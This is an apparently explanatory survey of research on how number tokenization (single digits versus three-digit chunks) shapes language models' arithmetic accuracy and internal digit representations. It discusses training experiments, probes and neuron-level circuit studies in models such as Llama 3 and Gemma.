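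The 2024 Hugging Face experiment trained models with the Llama architecture on about 120 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. It compared GPT-2's pure BPE, Llama 3's three-digit chunks and DeepSeek's single digits, along with right-to-left versions of the first two. It then tested the models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems after five worked examples. The table gives average accuracy.

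| Digits in the numbers | Pure BPE | Threes from the left | Threes from the right | Single digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| 2 | 37% | 43% | 46% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| 4 | 3% | 4% | 6% | 18% |
| 5 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% |

Single-digit tokenization clearly does better on operands of three or more digits. The smaller gaps are harder to interpret. The models that group digits from the left and from the right differ by three points on one-digit operands, even though both split those operands into the same tokens, so the difference may be chance. To estimate the noise, Hugging Face trained three more models with its most variable tokenizer, pure BPE, from different random starting points.

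On problems with three-digit operands, both three-digit schemes encode each operand as a single token, so misalignment between operands can't explain why the single-digit model still got more than twice as many problems right. One likely reason is that it has far fewer pairs of tokens to learn. Grouping digits from the right improved accuracy on most operations but not multiplication. It didn't help pure BPE much, because that tokenizer can still split a group of three digits irregularly.

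However, all these models were poor at arithmetic. A model that gets 26% of three-digit problems right makes too many kinds of mistakes for researchers to infer much about its procedure from them. The gaps between tokenizers were also smaller on simple word problems, although pure BPE still generally did worst.

In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 0.1, 0.9 and 3 billion parameters, each on a single task with numbers of up to eight digits. They compared tokens of one, two and three digits, always lining up the chunks by decimal place, which removed misalignment from the comparison. Single-digit tokens gave the best results on whole-number addition, decimal addition and whole-number multiplication, with a large lead on numbers longer than those in training. Longer tokens improved in bigger models but never beat single digits.

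Yang and colleagues compared their models after equal numbers of training examples, whereas Hugging Face used equal numbers of tokens. Single-digit tokenization performed better in both comparisons, so the choice of training budget probably does not explain its advantage.

Longer tokens usually help large models with words, and Yang and colleagues suggest three reasons why numbers are different. Any two number tokens can be joined to make another valid number, so the vocabulary grows tenfold with each extra digit. A few words are very common and most are rare, but numbers lack this pattern, so giving common numbers their own tokens helps less. Finally, predicting the next part of a number often requires a calculation. These reasons are plausible, but the experiments did not test them separately.

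### Separate tokens for reading and writing

A tokenizer normally determines both what a model reads and what it writes, so neither of these studies can show whether long tokens are harder because the model reads them or because it writes them. Baeumel and colleagues separated the two effects in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*.

The researchers trained small transformers, with four layers and about 3.4 million parameters, to add two numbers whose sum is at most 999. Every model had the same vocabulary of 1,003 tokens: the numbers from 0 to 999, the plus and equals signs, and a filler token. The researchers could therefore present a number as three digits or as one token without changing the model. They chose the format separately for the question and the answer, which gave four conditions. For each condition they trained 180 models, using 18 combinations of training settings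 with ten random starting points each.

They also reversed the digits, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. A model that writes single digits then starts with the units and needs no lookahead, because each carry comes from a column it has already written. No answer has more than three digits, so the task has no length mismatch either. The experiment therefore tests only the effect of the number of digits per token.

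The researchers argue, in what they call the output supervision view, that tokenization determines how much of the answer the model must work out at each step. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the correct next token more probable. A model that writes 578 as one token must work out all three digits before it writes anything, while a model that writes one digit per token works out only the next digit and can use the earlier ones. A random guess at one step is right one time in ten for the digit model and one time in a thousand for the whole-number model, although both have the same chance of guessing the complete answer.

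Baeumel and colleagues are only partly right that the whole-number model gets no partial credit for correct digits, because narrowing the answer to numbers that share those digits lowers its training loss. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. If the answer is 578, a whole-number model that divides its probability evenly among the ten numbers from 570 to 579 has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30, compared with 6.91 if it divides it evenly among all thousand numbers. A digit model that is certain of the 5 and the 7 but divides its probability evenly among the ten possible last digits also has a total loss of 2.30. But the digit model has a separate loss for each digit, so training penalizes each wrong digit separately, and the model receives the correct earlier digits as input while it learns to predict the next.

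### How far the input matters

The models that used digit tokens for both input and output learned quickly and reliably. Those that used whole-number tokens for both often failed to converge and ended with lower accuracy. When the researchers mixed the two formats, models with the same output format had similar training curves. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the output tokens determine performance and that the form of the input hardly matters.

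Their accuracy figures fit this conclusion less well. The table gives average accuracy for the best saved versions of the models, five per condition with reversed digits and four with digits in normal order. The normal-order averages are calculated from the individual scores in the paper.

| Question | Answer | Exact answers, reversed digits | Exact answers, normal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits | digits | 100% | 100% |
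| digits | whole number | 98.9% | 95.7% |
| whole number | digits | 98.6% | 100% |
| whole number | whole number | 85.3% | 89.9% |

With reversed digits, accuracy falls sharply only when both the question and the answer use whole numbers. Changing the answer from digits to a whole number lowers accuracy by 1.1 points if the question is in digits and by 13.3 points if it is in whole numbers. Changing the question in the same way lowers accuracy by 1.4 points if the answer is in digits and by 13.6 points if it is a whole number, so the input matters as much as the output. The worst of the five models that read digits and wrote whole numbers got 96.8% right, while the best of the five that used whole numbers throughout got 89.4%.

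The training curves show how runs usually go, and runs with whole-number answers are unreliable. The best checkpoints show what a model can learn when a run goes well, and in these, digit input almost removes the disadvantage of whole-number answers. Baeumel and colleagues chose these checkpoints to study their internals, apparently by their scores on the same 500 test problems that the table reports. Choosing them this way would inflate the reported scores of models whose accuracy fluctuates during training, because a checkpoint could be picked for a lucky score.

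The normal-order results support the researchers better, since both kinds of model that write digits reach 100% and both that write whole numbers fall short. But the last row shows how noisy the scores are. Digit order makes no difference to a model that uses whole numbers throughout, because each number is one token either way, so the two averages, 85.3% and 89.9%, come from running the same experiment twice. Differences in starting points and checkpoint selection can therefore produce gaps of about five points. This makes the gap between 95.7% and 89.9% weak evidence, though the 13.6-point gap with reversed digits is much larger.

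The models that used whole numbers throughout got the hundreds digit right in 96.4% of the reversed-order tests, the tens digit in 92.2% and the units digit in 85.7%. About 97% of their wrong answers therefore had a wrong units digit, and about half had the correct tens digit. Column addition would produce the opposite pattern, because the units column is the only one that never receives a carry. Judging by these errors, the models may well estimate the size of the answer instead of adding columns. But this conclusion can't be extended to transformers in general, because the same design trained on the same sums does not show the pattern when either the question or the answer is in digits.

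A token that covers a whole number doesn't have to make arithmetic hard, either. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (ICML 2026) represents each number as a single token built from its binary floating-point form, the format computers use to store decimals. With these tokens, even small language models learned basic arithmetic nearly perfectly. The binary code has an internal structure that the model can use, whereas ordinary number tokens are unrelated labels. The difficulty in Baeumel and colleagues' experiment may therefore come more from the unrelated labels than from the length of the tokens.

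### Later digits before the model writes them

Baeumel and colleagues also used probes to test which digits of the answer a model has worked out at the equals sign, just before it starts writing. They expected a model to compute only what its next token requires, which they call the minimal computation hypothesis. They probed the same checkpoints using 5,000 sums that were not in the test set, with 4,000 for training the probes and 1,000 for checking them.

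With reversed digits, the results matched the prediction. In models that write digits, a probe could read the first digit of the answer, but its accuracy on the other two stayed near the 10% expected by chance. In models that write whole numbers, all three digits were available by the last layer, although a simple probe had difficulty reading the units digit in models that used whole numbers throughout.

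In the normal order, the first digit depends on carries from digits the model has not yet written, so the researchers expected to find some trace of the later digits. The table gives the accuracy of the simplest probes in the last layer for the two kinds of model that write digits.

| Question | Second digit, reversed | Second digit, normal | Third digit, reversed | Third digit, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
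| digits | 11% | 29% | 10% | 13% |
| whole numbers | 12% | 69% | 18% | 56% |

The later digits became easier to read, as the researchers predicted. The probes could read the third digit more than half the time when the question was written in whole-number tokens, but only 13% of the time when it was written in single-digit tokens. Perhaps a model that receives all three digits of an operand in one embedding tends to process them together. The input tokens, as well as the output tokens, affected what the model represented internally.

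All the models in this table's normal-order columns got every test sum right, so they have no errors to analyze, but they seem to prepare their answers differently. The probes measure only what is easy to read from the internal values, so a low score does not prove that the information is missing.

### Layout and carrying with one tokenizer

Changing the tokenizer also moves the digits to different positions in the sequence, so matched models may differ because of number layout as well as chunk size. Layout alone can have a very large effect. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) kept single-character tokens throughout and changed only how the sums were laid out and which sums the models trained on.

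The first model had one layer and trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, written in the form 49+07=056. These sums contain all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, so the training data covered every step of column addition. The model got 92.0% of the sums right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero, as 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%. He tried several ways of encoding positions, including some designed to match digits by decimal place, and none helped. Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the longer one to 44.3% but lowered it to 58.9% on the shorter one.

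A researcher who went straight from two-digit to three-digit sums would find almost no correct answers and might attribute the errors to carrying. The zero-padded sums rule out that explanation because they contain the same carries as the unpadded ones.

Once a model had seen both layouts, carrying became a separate problem. In the training sums, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens carry and 0 if they do not. A model can learn to write this digit as a marker for the carry without learning to add the hundreds digits of the operands as well. For 289 + 173 = 462, the marker would be 1 where the correct digit is 4. Shintani found that the model was much more likely to write the marker than the correct digit. Extra training examples aimed at this mistake made the correct digit more likely than the marker, whereas the same amount of repeated material did not. Accuracy on real three-digit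 sums was still only 2.5 to 4.5%, depending on the type of sum.

The model now often got the top digits right but the lower digits wrong. Examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones helped most, and a larger version with two layers then got 72 to 75% of the three-digit sums right. When its first two digits were correct but the answer was wrong, the tens digit was the only mistake in 95 to 97% of cases. In a separate experiment, the tens digit tended to be too low when the tens column did not carry and too high when it did.

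Tokenization does not explain these mistakes, since every model used the same character tokens. The tens errors in particular could easily be misread as a carrying bug, though they appeared only after Shintani had repaired the earlier failures. The models are tiny, and before the repairs their training data contained no operand above 99. A large language model is trained on numbers of many lengths, so one extra zero is unlikely to affect it this severely.

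### Comparisons across tokenizers in published research

Most published comparisons of language models' arithmetic do not control for tokenization. Baeumel and colleagues collected 120 papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning from four computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, searched each paper for the string "token", and checked by hand whether it mentioned how many digits a token holds.

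| What the paper does | Papers |
|---|---|
| States how the tested models split numbers | 11 |
| Compares single-digit and multi-digit models without saying so | 83 |
| Tests only one of the two types, without saying so | 20 |
| Cannot be classified, because a tokenizer is undisclosed | 6 |

Of the 11 papers that state the tokenization scheme, three compare models of both types and discuss how the difference affects the comparison. Four study only one type because of this effect, two train their own models, and two mention tokenization only as background.

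Baeumel and colleagues do not claim that tokenization changed the conclusions of the 83 papers. Its effect could be negligible in some and decisive in others, and readers cannot tell which. Many such papers use word problems, where Hugging Face found smaller differences between tokenizers than in plain arithmetic. But the survey may understate the problem, because it counts GPT-J, which uses pure BPE and splits numbers irregularly, as the same multi-digit type as Llama 3, which splits them into regular groups of three digits. A paper that compares only those two models would fall among the 20, although they split numbers very differently.

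The survey may also miss some work on arithmetic, because the researchers selected papers by words in the title and left out borderline cases. They propose that papers report how a model tokenizes numbers alongside its size and training data, and that comparisons group models by number tokenization.

### From small models to large ones

The basic point of the output supervision view applies to a model of any size, but Baeumel and colleagues say that their experiment cannot predict how much harder longer output tokens make the task for larger models. Llama 3 8B almost always gets the hundreds digit of three-digit sums right, so a larger model can learn what their small models often could not. Commercial models use the same tokenizer for reading and writing, so repeating the two-by-two design would require training new models.

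The advantage of single digits may also depend on the length of the numbers. Yang and colleagues trained on at most eight digits, and Hugging Face's results go up to five. On the much longer numbers in Bie and colleagues' tests, single-digit models misaligned the columns more often, so their advantage might shrink or disappear there.

Post-training adds further differences, because developers now reward models for correct final answers and let them write out intermediate steps. None of the from-scratch experiments covers this.

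These experiments also do not show that a developer could improve an existing model by switching it to single digits. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on their number tasks, and 800 steps of ordinary training improved it considerably. When they also changed its tokenizer or position encoding, performance dropped because the change disrupted what the model had already learned. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?*, another ICML paper from 2026, tested three alternatives to a standard BPE tokenizer. One moved to controlled digit chunks through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Another gave numbers a special encoding, and the third worked on bytes, which made every digit a separate unit. None offered a better combination of arithmetic and general language ability than BPE.

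The TokSuite models could help fill the gap between three-digit toy problems and commercial systems. They share an architecture and initial weights and were trained on ordinary text, but some of their tokenizers split numbers irregularly, some into three-digit groups and some into single digits. Altıntaş and colleagues tested them on only a small set of elementary mathematics questions, built from 20 originals, so whether their errors on longer sums follow their token boundaries still needs testing.

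## Checking a diagnosis against the network's internals

Re-tokenizing a model's input or training matched models can show that an error depends on the token boundaries, but because both methods only compare answers, they cannot distinguish two procedures that would give the same answers. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also check whether its activations, the values that each layer computes for each token, contain the information the proposed procedure needs.

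### Errors that are close in digits

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began with the errors Llama 3 8B made on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, all with answers below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the units digit. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, the model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831 or 834. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern on sums of 15 numbers.

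A model that worked with approximate sizes would often make near misses, such as 121 for 120, which is an error of about 1%, and would rarely be off by exactly 100. It would also find it easier to compare 121 with 821 than 121 with 122. Llama 3 8B picked the larger of two numbers 94% of the time when they differed only in the units digit, 97% when they differed in the tens and 92% when they differed in the hundreds. Levy and Geva inferred that the model represents each digit separately.

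Token boundaries cannot explain these errors, because Llama 3 writes 833 as a single token. But the errors don't show which step failed. The model would answer 823 if it lost part of the carry from the units column or if it misread 238 as 228.

### Reading digits from a circle

Levy and Geva trained circular probes to look for the digits inside the model. A circular probe converts the activations into a point on a circle where the ten digits are evenly spaced, with digit t at (cos 2πt/10, sin 2πt/10), so the angle gives the digit. They trained one probe for each decimal place on 1,800 of the numbers from 1 to 2000 and tested it on the other 200, using the activations at each number's last token. They counted a number as correct only if the probes got all of its digits right.

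| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Digits per token | up to three | one |
| Base 10, average from layer 3 on | 91% | 92% |
| Base 10, best layer | 96% | 100% |
| Base 5, average from layer 3 on | 67% | 72% |
| Other bases from 2 to 14, average from layer 3 on | 16% or less | 13% or less |
| Whole number on a single circle, average from layer 3 on | less than 1% | less than 1% |

The other bases serve as a control. If the probes were flexible enough to find any code in the activations, they would have read base 7 about as well as base 10.

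A probe can show that information is available but not that the model uses it, so Levy and Geva also changed the activations. Given "375 + 0 =", Llama 3 8B answers 375. At layer 3, they reversed the direction of the part of the activations that the tens probe reads. The digit opposite 7 on the circle is 2, so the model should now answer 325. They repeated this for each digit of every number from 0 to 999.

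The model gave the exact target number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. In about half of cases the answer was close to the target, for example with the changed digit off by one. Shifting the activations along a straight line that represents the number's size instead produced the exact target less than 1% of the time.

This is good evidence that the model uses the circles, but most of the edits failed to produce the exact number. Levy and Geva also multiplied the reversed part by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number, so the activations were far from their normal range. Adding 0 only requires copying the number, so the test doesn't show that the model adds with these digits. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may also represent numbers in other ways.

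### Whether the digits come from the tokenizer

Mistral and Llama 3 both represent numbers internally by their base-10 digits. Mistral's result alone would be weak evidence about its procedure, because its tokenizer already separates the digits. But Llama 3's tokenizer turns 375 into a single token, whose ID carries no information about the 3, the 7 or the 5. Llama 3 must have learned from its training text that 375 contains these digits, so the tokenizer can't be their direct source.

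The results for numbers above 999 strengthen the case. Llama 3 splits 1375 as 137|5, so its tens digit is the last digit of the first token, while in 375 the tens digit is in the middle of the only token. About half of the test numbers had four digits, so even if the probes were right on every shorter number, an overall accuracy of 91% means they were right on about 80% of the longer ones. The same tens probe therefore works wherever the tens digit is in its token. In a related test, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) recovered the earlier tokens of longer numbers from the activations at the last token, with 99% accuracy for the token just before it.

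Levy and Geva also tried their probes on numbers written as words, from "zero" to "fifty", which have quite different tokens. Without further training, the probes read 68.6% of them correctly at the best layer.

The tokenizer may still matter indirectly. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how models come to represent the numbers from 0 to 999. They found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in the embeddings of every kind of language model they examined, and even in the frequencies of the number tokens in the training text. A pattern that repeats every ten numbers is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned digits.

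A stricter test is whether a simple probe can read a number's last digit from its embedding. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens with Llama 3's tokenizer. The probe scored 85 on a transformer, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It did no better than chance on an LSTM, an older type of network, although the LSTM's embeddings had an even stronger pattern that repeats every ten numbers. The probe also failed on the transformer when Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to its frequency. So the readable digits seem to come from how numbers occur alongside words and other numbers. Levy and Geva's probes met a similar standard, because they could read the digits of numbers outside their training set.

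For models trained only on addition, Fu and colleagues found that the tokenizer determines whether such patterns emerge. If the answer takes several three-digit tokens, the model must compute each one as a sum modulo 1000 (the remainder after dividing by 1000), which pushes it towards circular representations. When the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the result varies with the training method. The digit representations in Llama 3 therefore cannot come directly from its tokens, but having to write long answers in chunks could have encouraged the model to learn them.

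### Separate neurons for separate digits

A model could represent numbers as digits without adding them digit by digit. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also compute each digit of the answer separately. In four models, they looked at neurons, the units in each layer that each compute a single value from the layer's input. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B have tokens of up to three digits, while Gemma 2 9B has single-digit tokens.

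They selected the neurons in three steps:

1. They ran 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers with three-digit answers and no carries, and recorded the neurons' activity at the equals sign.
2. They grouped the sums by the problem in one column. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all have 7 + 1 in the units column.
3. They gave each neuron a Fisher score, which is high if its activity is similar within these groups and differs between them, and kept the neurons above a threshold.

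This produced a set of neurons for each column. Baeumel and colleagues call each set a digit-position circuit. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular task. In Llama 3 8B, the three sets were largely distinct.

One way to test whether the model uses these neurons is to swap their activity between two sums. For example, the model computes 347 + 231 = 578, but its units neurons are given the activity they had during 261 + 512 = 773. If the units neurons produce only the units digit, the model should answer 573, which combines the first two digits of 578 with the last digit of 773. The table shows how often the answer changed in this way over 200 pairs of sums. In each of these pairs, the two sums shared their first number and differed in every digit of the second.

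| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

If the model computed its answer without separating the columns, it would rarely write 573, which is not the answer to either sum. The result is therefore strong evidence that the model does at least part of the computation digit by digit, even though it writes the whole answer as one token.

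The circuits are less precise than the example suggests. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the neurons in each layer belonged to one of the circuits, so the method mostly divides up the layer rather than isolating a small mechanism. Swapping the units neurons lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points. The intended answer gained 31 points, and the answer with both the tens and the units from the other sum gained 11. Nearly 30 points went to answers that no combination of the two sums' digits could produce, so the swap disrupted the computation about as much as it redirected it. The rates in the table are also probably somewhat too high, because they use the threshold that worked best for each circuit.

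The main experiments contain no carries, and Llama 3 answered every sum in them correctly, so they provide little evidence about the errors that researchers usually want to explain. In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues ran 347 + 231 = 578 with the tens neurons set as in 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens column carries. The model could change only the tens digit and answer 528, or add the carry as well and answer 628. The probability of answers like 528 rose much more than that of answers like 628, and they conclude that a separate mechanism probably handles carries.

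### One pathway or three

In the work on lookahead, the same swap in Gemma 2 9B changed the hundreds digit from 5 to 6, so the tens neurons there did pass on the carry. Llama 3 writes all three digits at once, so it needs its tens neurons to produce a tens digit. At the equals sign, Gemma writes only the hundreds digit, which the tens column can affect only through a carry.

The published summaries differ on how much tokenization matters. *Modular Arithmetic* describes digit-position circuits as existing regardless of the model's size or tokenization. Baeumel and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on output supervision, say the same study found that models with multi-digit tokens develop three pathways and models with single-digit tokens develop only one.

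The detailed results for Gemma in the appendix fit neither summary exactly. At this step, the hundreds circuit covers 70 to 90% of the neurons in each layer and persists to the last layer. The tens circuit, which the 2026 summary leaves out, is large from layer 28 to layer 31 and then shrinks sharply. No neuron met the threshold for the units. The claim that such circuits exist under any tokenization is true only in the weak sense that Gemma also has neurons that respond to particular columns.

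The causal evidence is also weaker for Gemma. Swapping its hundreds neurons raised the probability of the other sum's digit by 87 to 92 points, but Baeumel and colleagues call this somewhat trivial because the swap replaces most of each layer. They also searched for neurons only at the equals sign. Gemma may well process the units two steps later, when it writes them, and a search at each answer digit could test this.

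The 2026 paper calls the comparison indirect evidence because each of these models reads and writes with the same tokenizer. The comparison also relies on only one model with single-digit tokens. Its result still agrees with the paper's probes of small models trained from scratch. The paper recommends that anyone making a claim about a model's internal mechanism report how many digits the model writes at each step.

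### Circuits for numbers that fit in one token

Two of the best-known accounts of arithmetic in language models apply only to numbers that the model reads and writes as single tokens.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They replaced the activity of individual neurons to see which affected the answer, and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to compute it. That share is far below the 60% in *Modular Arithmetic*, because a neuron can respond to a column's digits without affecting the answer.

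Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to properties such as an even first number. Each neuron slightly raises the probability of matching answers, and 158 ends up most likely because many neurons raise its probability. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the problems that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorized table.

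Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B quite differently. They propose that these models represent a number a by its size and by its position on several circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The circles and the linear part together form a helix, a line that winds around as it rises. To add two numbers, a model adds their angles. In 36 + 58, the numbers are at 216° and 288° on the circle with period T = 10. These add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 4. On the circle with T = 100, the angles 129.6° and 208.8° add up to 338.4°, the position of 94. The linear part distinguishes 94 from 194. Kantamneni and Tegmark confirmed that replacing activations with values from the fitted helix preserved much of the models' ability to answer, but they could not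 isolate the step that combines the angles.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Baeumel and colleagues looked at the highest-scoring neurons in their circuits. One in the units circuit responds to even results, and one in the hundreds circuit responds to results from 900 to 999. They suggest the heuristics may be fragments of digit-by-digit computation, though they examined these neurons only by eye.

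| Study | Numbers added | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | single tokens; below about 1,000 for Llama 3 | one token |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | 0 to 99 | one token |
| Baeumel and colleagues (2025) | three digits, mostly no carries | one token, or the first digit in Gemma |

Each number in these problems is a single token, so the operands' chunks always line up, the answer never gains an extra token, and no carry crosses a token boundary. GPT-3.5's wrong fourth digit, the one-token shifts, and the carries lost between chunks can occur only in numbers with more than one token. The studies mostly describe what a model does inside a chunk, which errors between chunks don't reveal.

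The three studies don't completely cover how a model adds chunks within a long sum. A model with three-digit tokens often has to add two chunks such as 762 and 583, write 345 and carry a 1. Nikankin and colleagues excluded sums this large because a result such as 1345 takes two tokens, and the other two studies also kept their sums below 1,000. A helix that describes numbers up to 99 may not extend unchanged to three-digit numbers, since Kantamneni and Tegmark found an abrupt change in GPT-J's number representation at 100.

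Nikankin and colleagues write that a similar analysis of models with single-digit tokens might reach different conclusions, because people's reliable methods depend on separating the digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma 2 9B must use additional steps to combine its digit tokens. Evidence that Llama 3 uses heuristics to add 226 and 68 therefore doesn't yet establish how it adds ten-digit numbers, let alone how Gemma does.

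Work from 2026 has often kept the restriction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found neurons for the units and tens digits of the answer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, again with numbers from 0 to 99. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model first adds 6 and 8 in base 10 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18 for several such tasks, which suggests that the single-token adder is a general component that could also be used in longer sums.

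### Sums of several tokens

Wen and colleagues also examined the activations inside Qwen3-4B, which writes numbers one digit at a time, at every digit of its answers to their ten-digit sums. In the last layer, the activations form ten clusters, one for each digit the model might write, and each cluster divides into three according to whether the incoming carry is 0, 1 or 2. Activations for wrong answers mostly lie in the gaps between clusters.

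When the model wrote a wrong digit, Wen and colleagues' probes could read both that digit and the correct one from its activations. The researchers then read the column sum and the carry estimate separately, checked whether they were consistent, and used this to correct some of the model's errors as it wrote. The wrong digit alone would not have shown that the activations contained the information for the right one. However, some of the probes were small neural networks, which may have done part of the addition themselves.

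*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) studied a small transformer that multiplies, with a space inserted before each digit of the answer. The model used each space to store the carry into the next digit. Singh and Strouse's controls made it unlikely that GPT-3.5 used added commas for extra computation, but a model trained with separators can evidently use them this way. The 2026 paper also argues that its result is compatible with reports of heuristics in large models, because ordinary training text never forced those models to carry systematically.

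None of these studies follows a carry between three-digit tokens in a large pretrained model, where the lookahead and noise explanations of Llama 3's errors differ. The swap experiment could be adapted to do this. In 111382 + 111634 = 223016, an experimenter could replace the activations at the token 382 with those for 312, which removes the carry out of the second chunk but leaves the hundreds digit unchanged. If the first answer token then changed from 223 to 222, the model would be using digits beyond the first one in the second chunk.
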